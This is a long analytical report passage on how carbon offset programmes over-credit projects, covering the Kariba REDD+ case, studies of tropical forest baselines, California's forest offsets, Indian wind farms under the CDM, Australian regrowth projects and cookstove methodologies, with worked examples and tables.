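Developers also had some freedom in choosing the risk map, which predicts where clearing will occur. Suppose a model forecasts 10,000 hectares of clearing across a region, and the project holds a tenth of the region's forest. If the clearing were spread evenly, 1,000 hectares would fall inside the project. A map based mainly on nearness to roads might put 3,000 hectares there, while one based mainly on nearness to towns might put only 200. VM0007 and VM0015 required the developer to make several maps and adopt the one that best reproduced past clearing. This rule is sensible, but it tests accuracy across the whole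 region, so maps that score about equally well can still place very different amounts of clearing inside the project.

Developers also helped write the rules. Wildlife Works, a company that develops REDD+ projects, wrote VM0009 with the firm ecoPartners, according to Verra's *Methodology for Avoided Ecosystem Conversion* (2014).

### Kariba

The Kariba project covered 784,987 hectares of woodland in northern Zimbabwe, part of it along the shore of Lake Kariba. Local people cleared trees for crops and firewood, and the project offered farm training, beekeeping and fire control to reduce this clearing. It began in July 2011 and was planned to last 30 years. Carbon Green Investments, a company based in Guernsey, ran the project, and the Swiss firm South Pole handled the carbon accounting and sold credits.

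South Pole first calculated that the project would prevent about 52 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions over the 30 years. Verra required the company to redo the work with an approved methodology. South Pole used VM0009, and the forecast rose to almost 200 million tonnes, because the model predicted that nearly all of the forest would disappear without the project. In *Kariba REDD+ Project Monitoring & Implementation Report 2014-2016*, prepared for South Pole, Marcarini and Reimer (2016) still expected about 51.9 million credits in total, while claiming 7.8 million tonnes of reductions for just two years.

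Verra suspended the project in October 2023, after a magazine article made serious allegations about it. By then auditors had verified reductions of 42 million tonnes. Verra had issued 26.8 million credits for sale and put another 5 million into its buffer pool, a shared reserve that covers losses from events such as forest fires. It had not yet issued credits for the remaining 10.1 million tonnes.

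VM0009 required the developer to check the forecast periodically by comparing predicted clearing in the reference area with actual clearing. In September 2025 Verra announced that its own review had found much less clearing in Kariba's reference area than forecast. Of the 26.8 million credits on sale, 15.2 million were excess, and buyers had already used 10.3 million of those to back claims about their own emissions.

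South Pole's own estimate was higher. reddmonitor, in *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project*, cites the news outlet Follow the Money, which obtained South Pole's satellite data and reported that the company put the excess at 27 million. The post, on a site that campaigns against such projects, complains that Verra never explained the difference. Most of it comes from what each figure counts. illuminem's *Kariba, a deliberately manufactured 'scandal'*, an opinion piece defending the project, gives a corrected total of 13.6 million tonnes, including 2 million for the buffer pool. Combining that with Verra's figures gives:

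| | Verified under the forecast (millions) | Supported by clearing in the reference area (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Issued for sale | 26.8 | 11.6 |
| Buffer pool | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Verified but not issued | 10.1 | 0 |
| Total | 42.0 | 13.6 |

The gap in the first row is Verra's figure of 15.2 million. The gap in the last row is 28.4 million, close to South Pole's figure of 27 million.

By Verra's figures, the project sold about 2.3 credits for each one that the corrected baseline supports. The real excess could be larger, because Verra corrected only the forecast. In Section 1, the excess was B − K, the baseline minus what would truly have happened. Verra replaced the forecast B with a figure based on actual clearing in the reference area, which is still above K if people were more likely to clear that area than the project forest. Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025) note in *Verra doesn't have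 a good solution for excess crediting* that several rating agencies had estimated a larger excess than Verra did. One of them, Sylvera, found in 2021 that the project had overstated future deforestation by 75–90% and the carbon in its trees by about a third (Sylvera, *Verra's Kariba REDD+ Decision and Market Impact Analysis*, 2025).

### How Kariba left with its debt unpaid

South Pole's *Kariba REDD+ has not over-issued, nor will it ever over-issue, carbon credits* (2023) argued that the VM0009 method corrects its own errors. The developer checks the baseline every ten years, and if the project has received too many credits, it receives fewer later. By this argument, credits and real reductions should match over the full 30 years.

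In principle this could have worked, because the project had twenty years left. The corrected total of 13.6 million tonnes over ten years is about 1.4 million a year, and at that rate the project would have needed roughly eleven more years to make up 15.2 million excess credits. But for those eleven years it would have had to pay for staff, fire patrols and audits with no new credits to sell. South Pole also said it had sold only about 23 million credits and expected that number to be in line with even a conservative revision of the baseline, but the revised baseline supports about half that many.

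Carbon Green Investments withdrew the project from the registry in 2024, as Verra's rules allowed. This left Verra with no later credits to withhold and no active project to penalise. Badgley and colleagues argue that the rules reward this behaviour, because a developer that forecasts too much deforestation can sell the excess credits early and leave when the correction is due.

Verra asked Carbon Green Investments to buy 15.2 million credits from other projects and cancel them. It also invited the holders of 4.9 million unused excess credits to give them up, and said that the credits buyers had already used would remain valid. Badgley and colleagues estimate that replacing the used credits would cost about $37 million, even at the price of the lowest-rated forest credits, which sold for about $3.60 each. Verra had started 2025 with less than $24 million in net assets, so it could not easily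 have paid for the replacements itself.

Carbon Green Investments disputed the finding in a letter quoted in NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*. The company said that Verra, not the developer, issues the credits, and that Verra had issued them after five audits. It asked why nobody had noticed a problem then, and demanded the documents behind the review. The request for documents is reasonable, but the audits are a weaker defence because they tested the project against VM0009, which allowed the project to keep its original forecast for ten years.

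In June 2026 Verra released the last part of its review, which covered trophy hunting, how income was shared with local people, and the project's finances. The auditors reviewed their earlier work and found no evidence that the project had broken the rules in those areas. Verra cautioned that the auditors could use only the evidence they had at the time of the original audits, because the withdrawal prevented them from gathering more. This part of the review did not revisit the baseline.

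South Pole had asked Verra to cancel the 2.5 million Kariba credits it still held. The company's *Response to Verra's final update on its Section 6 review* (2026) maintains that it applied VM0009 correctly throughout, and that the excess would have been corrected if the project had stayed in Verra's program. Verra's announcements don't contradict the first claim, since they attribute the excess to the gap between predicted and actual clearing. If South Pole is right, a developer could follow an approved method and still receive more than twice as many credits as its own reference area supported.

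### Estimating what would have happened without a project

Kariba might have been unusual. To find out how common the problem is, researchers estimate K for many projects by measuring afterwards what happened to similar forests that had no project. This is an observed-control baseline, and there are two main ways to build one.

One method is matching, in which a researcher divides the project forest into small plots and pairs each with a plot elsewhere that resembled it before the project began in features such as slope, distance from towns and history of clearing. Clearing on the plots outside the project then shows how much to expect without the project.

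The other is a synthetic control, a weighted mix of several outside areas whose combined deforestation matches the project's past. Suppose a forest lost 40, 50 and 60 hectares in the three years before its project began. Forest A lost 20, 30 and 40 hectares in those years, and forest B lost 60, 70 and 80. Neither forest is a good match, but their average matches exactly. The next year, the government cracked down on illegal clearing. Forest A lost 30 hectares and forest B lost 50, an average of 40. The project forest lost 35, so the project saved 5 hectares. A developer who extended the old trend would have forecast a loss of 70 hectares and claimed credits for 35.

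Something similar happened in the Brazilian Amazon, where in 2020 Thales West and colleagues compared 12 projects with synthetic controls and found that the projects had seriously overstated their savings. Mongabay's *REDD carbon and deforestation cuts in Amazon overestimated* (2020) reports that the baselines had not properly accounted for the government's separate success in reducing deforestation, so the developers were earning credits for some of that success.

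In 2023, West led a larger study of 26 project sites in South America, Africa and Southeast Asia. According to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), 18 of the sites had published enough about their baselines for a detailed comparison. An early version of the study contributed to a wave of news stories calling many offsets worthless.

Verra rejected the findings. In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), it pointed out that its registry held 93 REDD+ projects, so most were not in the sample. In a separate technical review, Verra objected that West and his co-authors had ignored social and economic causes of deforestation, used too few comparison areas, and chosen areas that probably faced no serious threat. The last objection would be the most damaging if true, because comparing a threatened forest with a safe one makes K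 look too low. A project that did a lot of good would then appear to have done very little.

### Results for 44 projects

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It combines six evaluations covering 44 projects, or 45% of those that had produced credits by 2020. The two evaluations led by West and a third by Tang and colleagues (2025), which covered 37 of the 44 projects, used synthetic controls. The other three used matching.

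Thirty-six of the 44 projects lost less forest than their controls, although the difference was statistically significant in only 12. The other eight lost more, significantly so in one case.

Even so, the projects claimed far more than they saved. Two averages describe by how much:

- The mean over-crediting ratio was 4.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 7.0. This is the average of the individual projects' ratios.
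- The aggregate ratio was 10.7, with an interval of 5.4 to 26.5. This is the total saving that all the projects claimed, divided by the total that the evaluations found.

An invented example with three projects shows how the mean ratio of claimed to actual savings can differ from the aggregate ratio. The first project claims to save 100 hectares and saves 50, a ratio of 2. The second claims 1,000 and saves 100, a ratio of 10. The third claims 400, but its forest loses 50 hectares more than its controls, so it has no meaningful ratio and is left out of the mean. The mean ratio is therefore 6. The aggregate ratio is 1,500 / 100 = 15, because it gives more weight to large projects and includes the third project's loss.

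Without the nine of the 44 projects that issued the most credits, the aggregate ratio falls from 10.7 to about 4.0. The mean of 4.1 therefore better describes a typical project that saved some forest, while the aggregate better describes the credits on the market as a whole. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more forest than they claimed.

A sample of 44 projects is a better answer to Verra's first objection than 26 was, but it is still not random because Swinfield and colleagues could include only projects that had published enough data.

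The objection about comparison areas is harder to settle. Swinfield's team ran one of the six evaluations, using a matching method called PACT. The team sampled points in each project and matched each with a control point outside the project, in the same country and type of ecosystem, that had the same land cover at three dates before the project began. The paired points also had similar elevation, slope, travel time and surrounding forest. The team repeated the matching 100 times with different samples and discarded any set in which the project and control points still differed noticeably. The controls are therefore unlikely to have been at obviously lower risk of deforestation than the projects.

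They could still have differed in ways that nobody measured, and the main worry is the value of the land. Swinfield and colleagues had no direct data on land value, so they used travel time to health care in 2019 as a stand-in. That is a poor measure of access to a sawmill, and it may partly reflect roads built after the projects began. One of the other evaluations found that a hidden factor would need to be several times as strong as the most influential measured factor to overturn the results. Researchers have also tested these methods on simulated forests, where the true rate of clearing is known, and found them reliable.

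The six evaluations are not fully independent. At least one author of the synthesis worked on five of them, and three rely on the same satellite map. Swinfield and colleagues calculated each project's confidence interval from the spread of the evaluations' results, so an error common to all six would not widen it. Some of the team also founded or serve as trustees of an initiative to bring such methods into credit markets. None of this shows that the finding is wrong, but the agreement between the evaluations is weaker evidence than agreement among six unrelated teams would be.

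The ratios also leave out some sources of excess credits. They compare hectares of forest, so they don't measure errors in estimates of how much carbon each hectare holds.

### Where the excess came from

Critics of these evaluations attributed the gap to the maps instead. The researchers used satellite maps that cover the whole tropics, while developers made their own maps of each area. If the general maps missed a lot of clearing, projects would seem to have prevented less than they did. The maps would have to miss about 90% of clearing in both projects and controls to explain a ratio of 10.7.

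Swinfield and colleagues compared the clearing rates that developers reported for 36 project areas with rates from a European Union map of tropical forests. The map showed more clearing, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17% in the developers' reports. With a broader definition of forest, the two sources gave similar rates. The researchers did not check the reference areas, because developers had not published clearing rates for them.

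The team then examined the reference areas of the 17 projects that had published maps of them. These areas were generally easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with. The reference area for Project 958 in Peru was next to the project, yet its average travel time was 13.8 hours, compared with 25.5 hours in the project. Forest covered 78% of the reference area at the start and 95% of the project. Roads and existing farms tend to attract more clearing, so using such an area as a reference is likely to overstate the threat to the project.

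To see how much each cause contributed, Swinfield and colleagues started with the independent estimate for these 17 projects and replaced its parts with the developers' figures, one at a time. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above:

| Change to the estimate | Median clearing avoided (% of forest a year) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None: matched controls minus project, both from the EU map | 0.18 | |
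| Use developers' figures for clearing in the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| Use developers' reference areas instead of matched controls | 0.64 | +57% |
| Adjust reference-area clearing to resemble developers' maps | 0.35 | −37% |
| Use developers' full forecasts | 0.95 | +78% |

The main causes were the reference areas, which accounted for 57% of the excess, and the forecasting models, which accounted for 78%. These shares add up to 135%, and the total is 100% only because another step reduced the gap.

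That step is also the least certain. Developers' maps showed about 58% as much clearing in the project areas as the EU map did, and the team assumed the same was true in the reference areas. Without this adjustment, the last step runs from 0.64 to 0.95, and the models' share drops from 78% to about 40%.

The order of the steps can also affect how much each one appears to add. Suppose a poor reference area and a poor model each double a baseline, taking it from 1 to 2 to 4. Whichever comes first appears to add 1 and the other appears to add 2, although both contribute equally.

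The 57% has another problem. The team used figures from before each project for the reference areas, but figures from after it began for the matched controls. If clearing fell everywhere between those periods, as it did in the Brazilian Amazon, some of that fall would be wrongly attributed to a badly chosen reference area. The share attributed to the models is whatever remained after the other steps, so it may include causes that nobody identified.

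With only 17 projects, most of the individual steps were not statistically significant. Clearing was about 1.7 times as high in the reference areas as in the matched controls, but even that difference could have been chance. The overall gap between 0.18% and 0.95% a year was significant. The evidence that these projects received too many credits is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much each step contributed.

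### Did developers pick the highest baseline?

None of this shows that developers inflated their baselines on purpose. Conservation projects of all kinds tend to be in remote places that few people want to farm. A developer also needs a reference area where some clearing has already happened, which is often nearer to a road. A developer acting in good faith could easily end up with the mismatch that Swinfield and colleagues found.

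A developer's choice among approved methods is better evidence of intent, because the developer could see how many credits each method would bring. West, Bomfim and Haya took four projects that had each used a different methodology and calculated seven alternative baselines for each project under the four sets of rules. On average, the highest alternative was more than 14 times the lowest.

| Project and methodology used | Lowest alternative (hectares cleared) | Highest alternative | Official baseline |
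|---|---|---|---|
| 1112, Brazil (VM0007) | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
| 944, Peru (VM0015) | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |
| 934, DR Congo (VM0009) | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
| 1396, Colombia (VM0006) | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |

Of the 28 alternatives, 23 were lower than the official baseline. If developers had chosen baselines without regard to the number of credits, the official ones should have fallen nearer the middle on average.

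Developers didn't always choose the most generous method, though. In Brazil and Peru, the highest alternative was two to three times the official baseline, so those developers could apparently have claimed much more. The Colombian project used VM0006, which generally gave the lowest baselines of the four methods, yet its official baseline was higher than all the alternatives. Its developer must have gained more from choices within the method, or from different data, than from the choice of method.

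Differences in data could explain part of the pattern in every project. West and colleagues did not have the developers' maps. For the Congolese project, they also had to estimate the official baseline from its reported emissions, and they used a reference area around the forest instead of the distant one. VM0006's instructions were unclear in places, which may have made their VM0006 baselines too low. The sample was also small, with only four projects.

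Swinfield and colleagues studied more projects and reached a similar conclusion. For most of them, the developer's method greatly overstated the saving, while another approved method, or the same one with different settings, would have given a more believable figure. In four projects, the VM0006 estimates were not significantly different from the independent ones.

That pattern could arise without anyone comparing methods to find the most profitable. A developer whose forecast came out low might have decided the project wasn't worth starting, so it would never have appeared in the registry. The remaining projects would have high baselines even if every developer had made just one honest forecast. At Kariba, South Pole's forecast almost quadrupled because Verra insisted on an approved method, though South Pole chose VM0009 itself. To show that a developer chose a baseline for the money, an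 investigator would need to know what other forecasts the developer had calculated and why it dropped them.

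## Projects that would have beaten the baseline anyway

Developers of tropical forest projects could raise their baselines by choosing a convenient reference area or model. A regulator can prevent this by setting the baseline itself. But developers still choose what to enrol, so a baseline that is right on average can be wrong for the projects that join, a problem known as adverse selection. The best-documented case is California's forest programme. Similar problems arose with wind farms in India and, according to critics, with regrowing forest in Australia.

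### How California credits a forest

California caps the emissions of its large polluters but lets them cover a small share with carbon credits. The limit is 6% for 2026 to 2030, according to *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021), a defence of the scheme by the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports that CARB had issued about 193 million credits by September 2020, more than 80% of them to forest projects. Some of the forests are as far away as Alaska and Maine.

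Nearly all of these projects involve "improved forest management", in which an owner agrees to keep more carbon in an existing forest, for example by letting trees grow longer between harvests. The baseline is an amount of carbon stored in trees instead of an amount emitted, so a lower baseline earns more credits. To set it, the owner models how the forest could be logged over the next 100 years, within the law and at a profit. Leaving aside various deductions, the project's first batch of credits is

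upfront credits = carbon in the forest now − average carbon over 100 years of modelled logging

Forest owners receive these upfront credits for carbon already in their trees, on the assumption that they would otherwise have logged some of them. The credits made up about 63% of all credits in California's programme, including those for non-forest projects.

To stop owners from claiming that they would have cut down everything, CARB doesn't let the modelled average fall below a floor called common practice. This is the average carbon per acre in forests of the same broad type in the same region, calculated from US Forest Service survey plots.

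Badgley's team found that 89% of the projects had baselines within 5% of the floor, which was common practice, and one project's documents describe using an optimisation method to get as close to it as possible. The number of upfront credits therefore depended mostly on common practice, which developers could not alter.

### Two forests with one average

Suppose a region has equal areas of wet forest and dry forest. Under ordinary management, the wet forest holds 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre and the dry forest holds 90, so common practice for the region is 120.

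One owner has 10,000 acres of ordinary wet forest, which holds 150 tonnes per acre, and plans to keep managing it as before. She models logging down to the regional average of 120 tonnes per acre and receives (150 − 120) × 10,000 = 300,000 credits without saving any carbon. Another owner has 10,000 acres of ordinary dry forest, which holds 300,000 tonnes less than it would at the average. He would get no upfront credits, so he stays out. The programme issues 300,000 excess credits, even though the regional average is correct.

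A third owner, also with 10,000 acres of wet forest, really was about to log down to 120 tonnes. She receives the same 300,000 credits and has earned all of them. CARB cannot tell her from the first owner by measuring their trees.

Separate averages would remove much of the error. If common practice for wet forest were 150 tonnes per acre, the first owner would get nothing, and a wet forest holding 170 tonnes per acre would earn 20 credits per acre. The third owner would also get nothing, although she would have logged the forest without the credits.

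The Southern Cascades, a region that runs inland from near the Pacific coast of northern California and southern Oregon, closely resembles this example. It combines three smaller areas whose mixed conifer forests average 150.5, 120.6 and 100.6 tonnes per acre, and common practice for all three was 121.8. An average forest in the wettest area, with 150.5 tonnes per acre, could therefore earn about 29 credits per acre as soon as it joined. Most of the region's projects are in that area. The rules were supposed to ensure that combining areas did not change an average by more than 10%, but the combined figure is 19% below the wettest area's average.

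### Recalculating the credits

To find out how much difference this made, Badgley and colleagues transcribed the records of 65 projects, which had received 102.1 million upfront credits. They used an algorithm to match each project to one or more of the Forest Service's detailed forest types, based on the tree species listed in its records, and averaged the carbon in survey plots of those types within the same region. They then recalculated the credits, assuming that each owner would have set the baseline at the new average. As a check, they repeated the calculation with CARB's own averages and got almost exactly the number of credits CARB had issued.

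The new averages were higher for most projects. Overall, the team estimated that CARB had issued 30.0 million excess credits (90% confidence interval: 20.5 to 38.6 million), or 29.4% of the credits they analysed (20.1% to 37.8%).

The project with the largest error was in New Mexico. Its forest was mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine, but the rules allowed it to enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which the common practice figure was zero. Any forest in that region could have earned upfront credits under this rule, and the project received 4.4 million. It held less carbon than the average for similar forests, so Badgley's team counted all of its credits as excess. CARB later raised the common practice figure to 8.74 tonnes per acre.

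Some projects appeared to be under-credited. Several were on California's northern coast in forests dominated by tanoak, a tree that sells for much less than redwood or Douglas fir. The new average for tanoak forest was 173.7 tonnes, compared with CARB's 205.15 for the region's conifers. But tanoak often takes over after loggers remove the conifers. The conifers may later grow back, so the lower average may not suit these forests in the long run.

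An excess of 29.4% implies an over-crediting ratio of about 1.4, much lower than the ratios for tropical forests. But this estimate corrects only the regional averages. ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond* explains that the researchers assumed every owner would otherwise have logged. If some owners had no plans to log, as in the example of the first wet forest, the true ratio is higher.

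*Improved assessment of baseline and additionality for forest carbon crediting* (2023), a study by a second team, led by Nina Randazzo of the Environmental Defense Fund, compared projects in the Southern Cascades with surveyed forests according to how similar their mix of species was, rather than sorting forests into types. At several sites, ecological differences explained all of the initial carbon, even when the comparison was limited to private land. The researchers concluded that these sites should have received no credits for it. They found a larger bias in the region than studies that used fixed forest types had found. In *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market*, the Environmental Defense Fund presented the result as a way to make forest credits more reliable.

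### The regulator's reply

CARB rejected the first of these studies. In a letter that ProPublica published in 2021, it argued that any carbon above its baseline is additional, and that the courts had upheld its method. If that were the definition of "additional", an inaccurate baseline could never cause over-crediting. But California law also requires that a reduction go beyond any reduction "that would otherwise occur", and the wet forest in the example would have kept its carbon anyway.

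CARB also objected, independently of this definition, that the researchers had tested only common practice and had ignored the legal and financial limits on logging that owners must include in their models. This objection would matter more if those limits often kept baselines well above the floor, but nearly all baselines were at or close to it.

Another objection was that the new averages relied on too few survey plots. Constance Best of the Pacific Forest Trust, who served on the working group behind the original rules, warned in *“Massive Over-Crediting” of California’s forest offsets?* (2021) that small samples could produce errors as large as the estimates themselves and make it easier to pick convenient plots. She is right that some individual results are very uncertain. The estimate for one Alaskan project runs from 8.4% under-credited to 36.7% over-credited. But the interval for the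 whole programme already includes this sampling error, and even its lower end is 20.5 million excess credits. CARB's own averages can also rest on small samples. One Alaskan average came from 79 plots and supported more than 9.5 million credits, with no allowance for uncertainty.

People are more likely to pick convenient plots when money depends on the choice. Badgley's team published its code, and nobody earned credits from its averages. If CARB adopted those averages, developers could look for forests that fit the new categories poorly.

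Best's strongest argument is that forests with a lot of carbon are rare in the United States because owners have usually logged them, and that a forest's owner or finances can change. A project that commits to keeping its carbon for 100 years may therefore prevent logging that nobody is planning today. This could justify some upfront credits, but it doesn't justify comparing a wet forest with a dry one, because the average for similar private forests already reflects how their owners log them.

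### Whether owners changed their management

If owners were giving up logging to earn credits, harvests on their land should have fallen compared with similar land nearby. Coffield, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits of California*, used satellite data to look for such a change at the state's 37 projects. In 12 of 16 projects that began by 2014, carbon accumulated more slowly after the start than in an equal period before it, and harvesting did not fall significantly overall. Growth had also slowed in other northern California forests, so the projects probably did not cause the slowdown, but there was no sign that they had sped up growth either.

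The carbon data ended in 2017, as little as three years after some projects began. Some changes in management take longer to show up in carbon data, and thinning a forest to reduce fire risk can temporarily lower the carbon it stores. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Badgley study, though the satellite data provide a separate test.

Coffield's team also looked at which land two timber companies chose to enrol. Green Diamond Resource Company drew its project's boundary around stands with a lot of tanoak. Tanoak held 35.2% of the project's carbon and redwood held 4.3%, compared with 17.9% and 25.2% on the company's other California land. The enrolled land had also seen less logging in the past. A company that wanted to protect some forest at the lowest cost would make the same choice, but Green Diamond still earned credits for leaving trees that it had less reason to cut.

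Sierra Pacific Industries did the opposite, enrolling or proposing land that it had logged more heavily. From 1986 to 2012, it logged this land 27% more than the rest of its California land. Forest recovering from heavy logging gains carbon without any help, and the company could keep logging elsewhere while it waited. However, this land may be unusually productive, in which case the company might have logged it again soon. The two companies chose very different land, but either choice could earn credits with little change in their logging.

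In PPIC's *Are Carbon Offsets Actually Working?*, a researcher who studied projects on company, family and tribal land across the United States also reports very little evidence that most of them changed how the forest was managed. *Academics once again find California forest offset protocol lacks additionality* (Pinto, 2023) reports that CARB pointed to potential biases in a 2023 study with similar findings.

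None of these findings requires anyone to have exploited the rules on purpose. *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (2021), an earlier summary by Badgley's team, notes that an owner could benefit from a low average without knowing about it. CARB said in 2021 that it would consider new evidence when it next revised the forest rules. In 2026 comments on other changes to the programme, Anew, a forest project developer, still described that revision as future work, now required by a 2025 state law.

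### Wind farms that needed no credits

Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the UN scheme that paid refrigerant factories to burn HFC-23, wind farms earned credits for replacing electricity from more polluting power stations. The baseline assumed that a wind farm would not exist without the credits. This was reasonable for India around 2000, when the country had almost no wind power and was not building more, but it was wrong for any farm profitable enough to be built anyway.

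The UN tried to screen out such farms. A developer had to show that the expected rate of return was below a benchmark without credit income and above it with that income. But the developer supplied the forecasts behind both figures, and officials had no good way to check them.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, used a test that didn't rely on developers' forecasts. They collected data on 1,346 wind farms completed in India from 1992 to 2013, 476 of which were registered for credits. They looked for pairs of farms built in the same state and year, one with credits and one without. If the farm with credits was larger, in a windier place and closer to a grid connection, they inferred that it would have been more profitable than the other even without credits. Since somebody had built the less profitable farm without credits, the more profitable one probably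 didn't need them either.

For example, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, received credits. In the same year, 2011, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt wind farm ten miles away at Surajbari without credits. The smaller farm was expected to produce about 5% less power per megawatt of capacity, and it was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

Of the 476 registered farms, 257 failed this test, and they accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum, because a farm that would have been built anyway passes the test if there is no worse farm to compare it with. If buyers used the credits in place of cutting their own emissions, the result was 28 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide.

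The inference would fail if the smaller farms had some hidden advantage, such as cheaper land or a customer willing to pay more. Calel's team repeated the comparison within villages, within types of developer and among farms with turbines from the same manufacturer. They calculate that a hidden factor would have to match the pattern of UN approvals almost perfectly to overturn the result. The other registered farms could have made up for the excess by encouraging more wind power only if each of their credits represented 2.12 tonnes of real savings. They would then have been responsible for half of all the wind capacity India built outside the scheme.

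A lottery would have given fewer credits to farms that failed the test. Developers' choices may explain part of this, since large, profitable farms can more easily afford to apply. Calel and colleagues put more of the blame on officials. India's government favoured the projects that contributed most to its development goals, and these tended to be large farms in good locations. The UN board had limited power and resources to reject them. A screening process can therefore make adverse selection worse if it favours the projects that need the money least.

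### Rain and regrowth in Australia

Australia's scheme has credited landowners for helping native forest regrow, mainly by reducing grazing in dry country. The baseline assumes that without the project, grazing animals would have kept the trees from coming back, and a computer model estimates how much carbon the new forest gains. But tree cover in these areas also rises after wet years and falls during droughts. A landowner could enrol only the land where trees were already returning because of rain.

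Andrew Macintosh, a former chair of the committee that oversaw the scheme's methods, tested this with colleagues in *Australian human-induced native forest regeneration carbon offset projects have limited impact on changes in woody vegetation cover and carbon removals* (2024). Across 182 projects, they found limited evidence of regrowth in the credited areas. Changes in tree cover there also largely matched those on adjacent land outside the projects, which suggests that rainfall or some other shared cause mattered more than the change in grazing.

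The Clean Energy Regulator, which issues the credits, has defended the projects, citing its audits and regular checks that the trees are on course to become forest. These checks help test the claim that little was growing, and satellite maps can miss young, scattered trees. But the checks are less useful for showing what caused the growth, because a forest that came back after rain would pass them too. Comparing the projects with neighbouring land is a better test of the cause, provided that land had as much room for new trees.

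## Cookstove projects that overstated fuel savings

Satellites can show how much forest is standing after a project, and meters record how much power a wind farm sells, but nobody keeps a similar record of the wood that families burn at home. Efficient cookstove projects therefore often have to estimate emissions with the project as well as without it.

About 2.4 billion people cook with smoky solid fuels or kerosene, which causes roughly 2% of global greenhouse gas emissions and contributes to 2 to 3 million early deaths a year, according to *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024). By May 2023, stove projects had earned about 78.9 million credits from Verra and Gold Standard, another large registry. Most used rules written by Gold Standard or the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM).

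### Why small errors multiply

In simplified form, a project that replaces open wood fires earns

credits = stoves in use × wood burned before × share of wood saved × share of wood that doesn't regrow × carbon dioxide per tonne of wood

New trees take up carbon, so if a forest regrows as fast as people harvest it, burning less of its wood saves little carbon dioxide in the long run. Only the share of wood harvested beyond what regrows, known as non-renewable biomass, counts toward that saving.

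Suppose a developer distributes 10,000 stoves and overstates each of the first four factors by half:

| Factor | True value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|
| Stoves in use | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Wood each household burned before (tonnes a year) | 2 | 3 |
| Share of wood saved | 30% | 45% |
| Share of wood that doesn't regrow | 40% | 60% |
| Credits a year, at 1.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of wood | 2,520 | 12,758 |

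Each of the four factors is overstated by 50%, so the project earns about 5 times as many credits as it should (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), although none of the claimed values looks absurd. Even if each factor were only 10% too high, the project would earn 46% too many credits.

Some of these errors are in the baseline and some are in the monitoring. The formula for excess credits in Section 1, B − K, is correct only if the observed emissions are right. If a project reports emissions of O′ but actually emits O, the excess becomes (B − K) + (O − O′). A stove developer can therefore earn excess credits by overstating the fuel burned before the project starts, understating the fuel burned after it starts, or both.

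### Where the numbers come from

Many projects rely on short surveys to measure stove use. In the default survey for AMS-II.G, a CDM methodology, households report whether they used the new stove in the past week or month. A household that says yes counts as using it all the time for the next one or two years, with a discount if it also reports using the old one. The interviewers work for the developer, and people tend to give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues cite research in which this tendency doubled reported use.

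Estimates of how much fuel people burned before the project can come from a default figure, published research or another survey. Few people know how many kilograms of wood they burn, and some may exaggerate to appear better off.

To estimate the share saved, some methodologies compare how efficiently the old and new stoves turn fuel into cooking heat:

share saved = 1 − (old efficiency / new efficiency)

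The CDM long assumed that an open wood fire was 10% efficient. If a new stove reaches 30% in a laboratory, the formula gives a fuel saving of 67%. In 2022 the CDM's Methodologies Panel recommended assuming 15% instead, which lowers the saving to 50%. If the new stove reaches only 25% in a real kitchen, the saving falls further to 40%.

Developers can also choose how to estimate the share of wood that doesn't regrow. Researchers had published detailed estimates by location eight years before the study, but every project in its sample used a higher figure, from either a CDM default or a CDM calculation tool. On average, the projects' figures were three times the published ones. The rules allowed this, but the consistent choice of higher figures suggests developers were responding to the incentive.

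### Replacing the projects' figures

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues studied 51 projects in 25 countries, which accounted for 40% of the credits issued under the methodologies they examined. They chose mostly large projects and added ten smaller ones at random. They included a project only if they could reproduce its credit calculation exactly. They then replaced the project's figures with values from published research. For the uncertain values, they ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing from a plausible range each time.

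| Factor | Projects | Published research | Over-crediting ratio from this factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed stoves in use | 86% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Meals cooked on the new stove | 98% | 52% | 1.4 |
| Meals that also used the old stove | 2% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Fuel burned before and after | Defaults, surveys or tests | Updated efficiencies and a plausible range of cooking energy | 1.4 |
| Wood that doesn't regrow | About 3 times the research values | Estimates by location | 1.7 |
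| Wood needed to make a tonne of charcoal | At least 4.8 tonnes | Replaced with direct estimates of charcoal emissions | 1.5 |
| Extra cooking because the new stove is cheaper to run | Often left out | Savings reduced by 22% | 1.0 |
| Emissions per unit of fuel | Defaults | Estimates for each cooking fuel | 0.6 |

The last factor caused under-crediting. An early agreement barred the CDM from crediting reduced deforestation, so its rules set stove baselines as if households would otherwise have burned fossil fuels, which made the baselines lower.

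With every factor corrected, the 26.7 million credits represented about 2.9 million tonnes of real reductions, a ratio of 9.2 (95% confidence interval: 7.0 to 11.5). The average of the individual projects' ratios was 27.6.

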